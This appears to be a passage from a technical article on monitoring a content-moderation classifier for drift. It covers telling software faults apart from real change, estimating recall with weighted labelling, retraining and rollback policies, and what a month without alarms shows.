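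In tabular data, a fault and a change in behaviour can look identical. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening falls if users lose interest, but also if the software fails to match users with their listening records and fills in zeros. More subscribers are likely to leave only in the first case.

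The table gives the average error of two methods that estimate the model's F1 without new labels. Importance weighting assumes that the users have changed, and gives more weight to old labelled records that resemble the new ones. Optimal transport here assumes that only the way data is recorded has changed, so it pairs new records with old ones and carries the old labels over.

| Estimate | Users became less active | Matching failed for half the users | Both |
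|---|---|---|---|
| Assume performance has not changed | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Importance weighting | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Optimal transport | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was right and did worse than assuming no change when it was wrong. Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce both kinds of change on old labelled data:

1. Use the logs to find which steps in the data pipeline have changed, and by how much.
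2. Create the same faults in the old records, for example by blanking the user's age as often as it is now missing.
3. Weight the old records so that the features without faults match current traffic.
4. Run the model on these records and compare its predictions with the known labels. This estimates current performance.
5. Undo one fault and repeat. The difference estimates how much that repair would help.

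When the subscriber records had missing data, the combined method's accuracy estimate was off by 3.0 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 6.3 for optimal transport. It was usually the best method on the other data sets too. For a content filter that uses account age, an engineer could blank that field in some of the stored labelled posts and measure recall again.

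A simulated twelve-week case shows how the method helps engineers decide what to repair. In week 6, user profile matching failed for many subscribers, but repairing it would have helped little. An error in the payment categories mattered more. By week 12, refreshing out-of-date listening data would have lowered F1. However, the method missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. The features used for weighting evidently did not reflect the cause.

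The main experiments used only artificial faults and assumed that engineers had already identified all of them. Estimates got worse as more faults went unidentified. The method has also been tried only on tables, where a failed look-up leaves a record in the log, unlike new slang in a post.

### Finding what changed

If the software is working properly, the next step is to see which segments and indicators moved, and when. A domain classifier can then list the posts that look least like the reference sample.

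The explanation is often an event that somebody else in the organisation already knew about, such as an advertising campaign or a launch in a new country. In their 2024 paper, Leest and colleagues suggest listing foreseeable events in advance. For each event, experts record how they expect the inputs to change, how sure they are, how long the change should last and how staff should respond. When drift occurs, software ranks the events by how well each explains the new data. They tested the ranking only on simulated events, and it can't separate two events that change the inputs in the same way. A written list would still help an engineer who did not build the classifier.

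### Labelling two samples

Reviewers should then label some of the most unusual posts and a random sample of passed posts. Labeling the unusual posts is the quickest way to find out whether the filter mishandles the new material. The random sample is needed to estimate how many harmful posts the filter misses overall, because the unusual posts are not representative. However, the random sample contains few harmful posts.

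An operator can combine the advantages of both by sampling some groups more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. The example filter passes about 2,400 posts a day that score within 0.5 of the threshold, and about 63 of these are harmful. The other 95,700 passed posts include about 37 harmful ones. If reviewers label 500 posts from each group, they will find about 13 harmful posts in the group near the threshold and probably none in the rest. To estimate total misses, the operator counts each harmful post found near the threshold as 4.8 and each one found elsewhere as 191.

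The second weight makes the total uncertain, because a single disguised threat among the 500 low-scoring posts would raise the estimate by 191 misses a day. If one turns up, the operator should label more low-scoring posts rather than dismiss it as an outlier.

### Adjusting or retraining

The operator can choose a remedy only after labelling. If the new posts are harmless and the filter handles them well, the monitor needs a new reference sample but the filter needs no change. If the filter blocks too many harmless posts, the operator can raise the threshold, but should check the new one on recently labelled harmful posts because the change may cut recall. If the filter misses a new kind of harm, it probably needs retraining.

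Sandoval and Topcu tested a repair procedure in 100 simulated drift episodes. Their system also uses its error estimators to reverse decisions that are probably wrong. After an alarm, the system gets labels for 300 items and updates the estimators without changing the classifier. It then tests the update on another 300 labelled items. The update passes if, compared with before the drift, recall has fallen by no more than 5 percentage points and the share of harmless items blocked has risen by no more than 5 points. If the update fails, the system gets more labels, up to 1,500 in total, before retraining the classifier.

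The procedure succeeded in 79 of 100 episodes, including 64 at the first attempt. It used a median of 600 labels per episode across all 100. When it used every available label, it succeeded in 87.

"Repaired" means only that performance was within tolerance, and many of the updates changed little. Among the 79 successes, recall rose in 44, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8, with a median gain of 1.4 points. The tests were also imprecise, because recall measured on 300 items had a standard error of 3 to 7 points. In the one episode that went on to retraining, the updated estimators failed their test on 300 items but later passed on 2,820, so the retraining may have been unnecessary.

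Rare harms would require many more labels. One of the test batches had 47 harmful items among 300, while 300 random posts from the example filter's traffic would include about three. Finding 47 in that traffic would take about 4,700 labels.

Retraining on faulty data can make a classifier worse. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, point out that adapting to inputs corrupted by a fault is an error. Their system retrains only if it detects drift, has enough labels and measures a drop in performance. Otherwise it alerts staff. A retrained model first handles a small part of the traffic (a canary release), and the system restores the old model if the new one does worse.

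These precautions had mixed results on 13 data streams. Before any real drift began, the system retrained only an eighth to a third as often as one that retrained at every alarm. But when a retraining was counted as no worse than one wrong prediction, removing the canary release improved overall results on 11 of the 13 streams, because the canary release kept the old model in use for longer. On a stream with corrupted data, the system restored old models but did worse than policies that simply retrained.

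The comparison counted every error equally, so it provides little evidence about a filter for which a miss is much worse than a false block. A canary release is also a weak check on recall when harm is rare. If the new model handles 1% of the example filter's traffic for a day, it receives about ten harmful posts. Stored harmful posts and newly labelled ones provide a better test before release.

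### Which indicators can detect each change

| Change | Indicators that can react | What the operator still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, such as a new topic or language | Embedding tests and PSI on features; scores, if the classifier treats the new posts differently | Labels for the new posts |
| Label shift, such as a rise in abuse | Flag rate, especially with CUSUM; KS and PSI on scores if the samples are large enough | Labels, to rule out a new harmless topic |
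| Concept shift because the platform rewrites its policy | None that uses the posts; the policy log records the change | Stored posts labelled under the new policy |
| Concept shift because an old word gains a new meaning | Counts of individual words | Someone to read the posts |
| Adversarial shift in posts that the filter used to catch | A falling flag rate; more disagreement with a second classifier | Labels for passed posts |
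| Adversarial shift from new attackers whose posts look ordinary | Usually none; word counts if attackers share a template | Random samples, and posts that a second classifier flags |
| A software fault or update | Stored posts scored again; version logs; shares of missing values and invalid scores | A repair, or a new measurement of recall |

### What a quiet month is evidence of

A month without alarms is stronger evidence that a change has not happened if the monitor was likely to detect that change. If the monitor has probability d of detecting the change within a month and probability f of raising a false alarm in a month without it, a month without alarms multiplies the odds that the change has happened by (1 − d)/(1 − f).

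Suppose an operator thinks there is a 20% chance that abusers adopted a new code this month, and the monitor's monthly false alarm rate, f, is 5%. If the monitor would detect the code 90% of the time, a month without an alarm lowers that chance to 2.6%. If it would detect the code only 8% of the time, the chance is still 19.5%. A month without an alarm can therefore be good evidence against a sudden rise in abuse but almost none against careful evasion.

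Repeated repairs can make the absence of an alarm even less informative. Sandoval and Topcu ran five series of attacks in which each attack was added to the monitor's reference after a successful repair. Two of the series ended with a new attack that raised no alarm. Without an alarm, the system obtained no labels, so nobody could confirm that the attack was harmless.

An operator who cites a quiet month should therefore state what the monitor compared, how large a change it could have detected, and when reviewers last measured recall. For the example filter, a suitable statement would be:

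From 1 to 30 June, the number of posts blocked each day stayed within the alarm limits set from traffic from 1 to 28 April. A lasting change of 50 or more blocked posts a day would probably have caused an alarm within two weeks, so the lack of alarms is evidence against such a change. It doesn't measure recall or rule out harmful posts that score like ordinary ones. Reviewers last measured recall in April, at 90% (95% interval: 86% to 94%), and the policy has not changed since. In June they also read 1,000 randomly chosen posts that the filter had passed and found one harmful post, which is consistent with about 2 to 550 missed posts a day.
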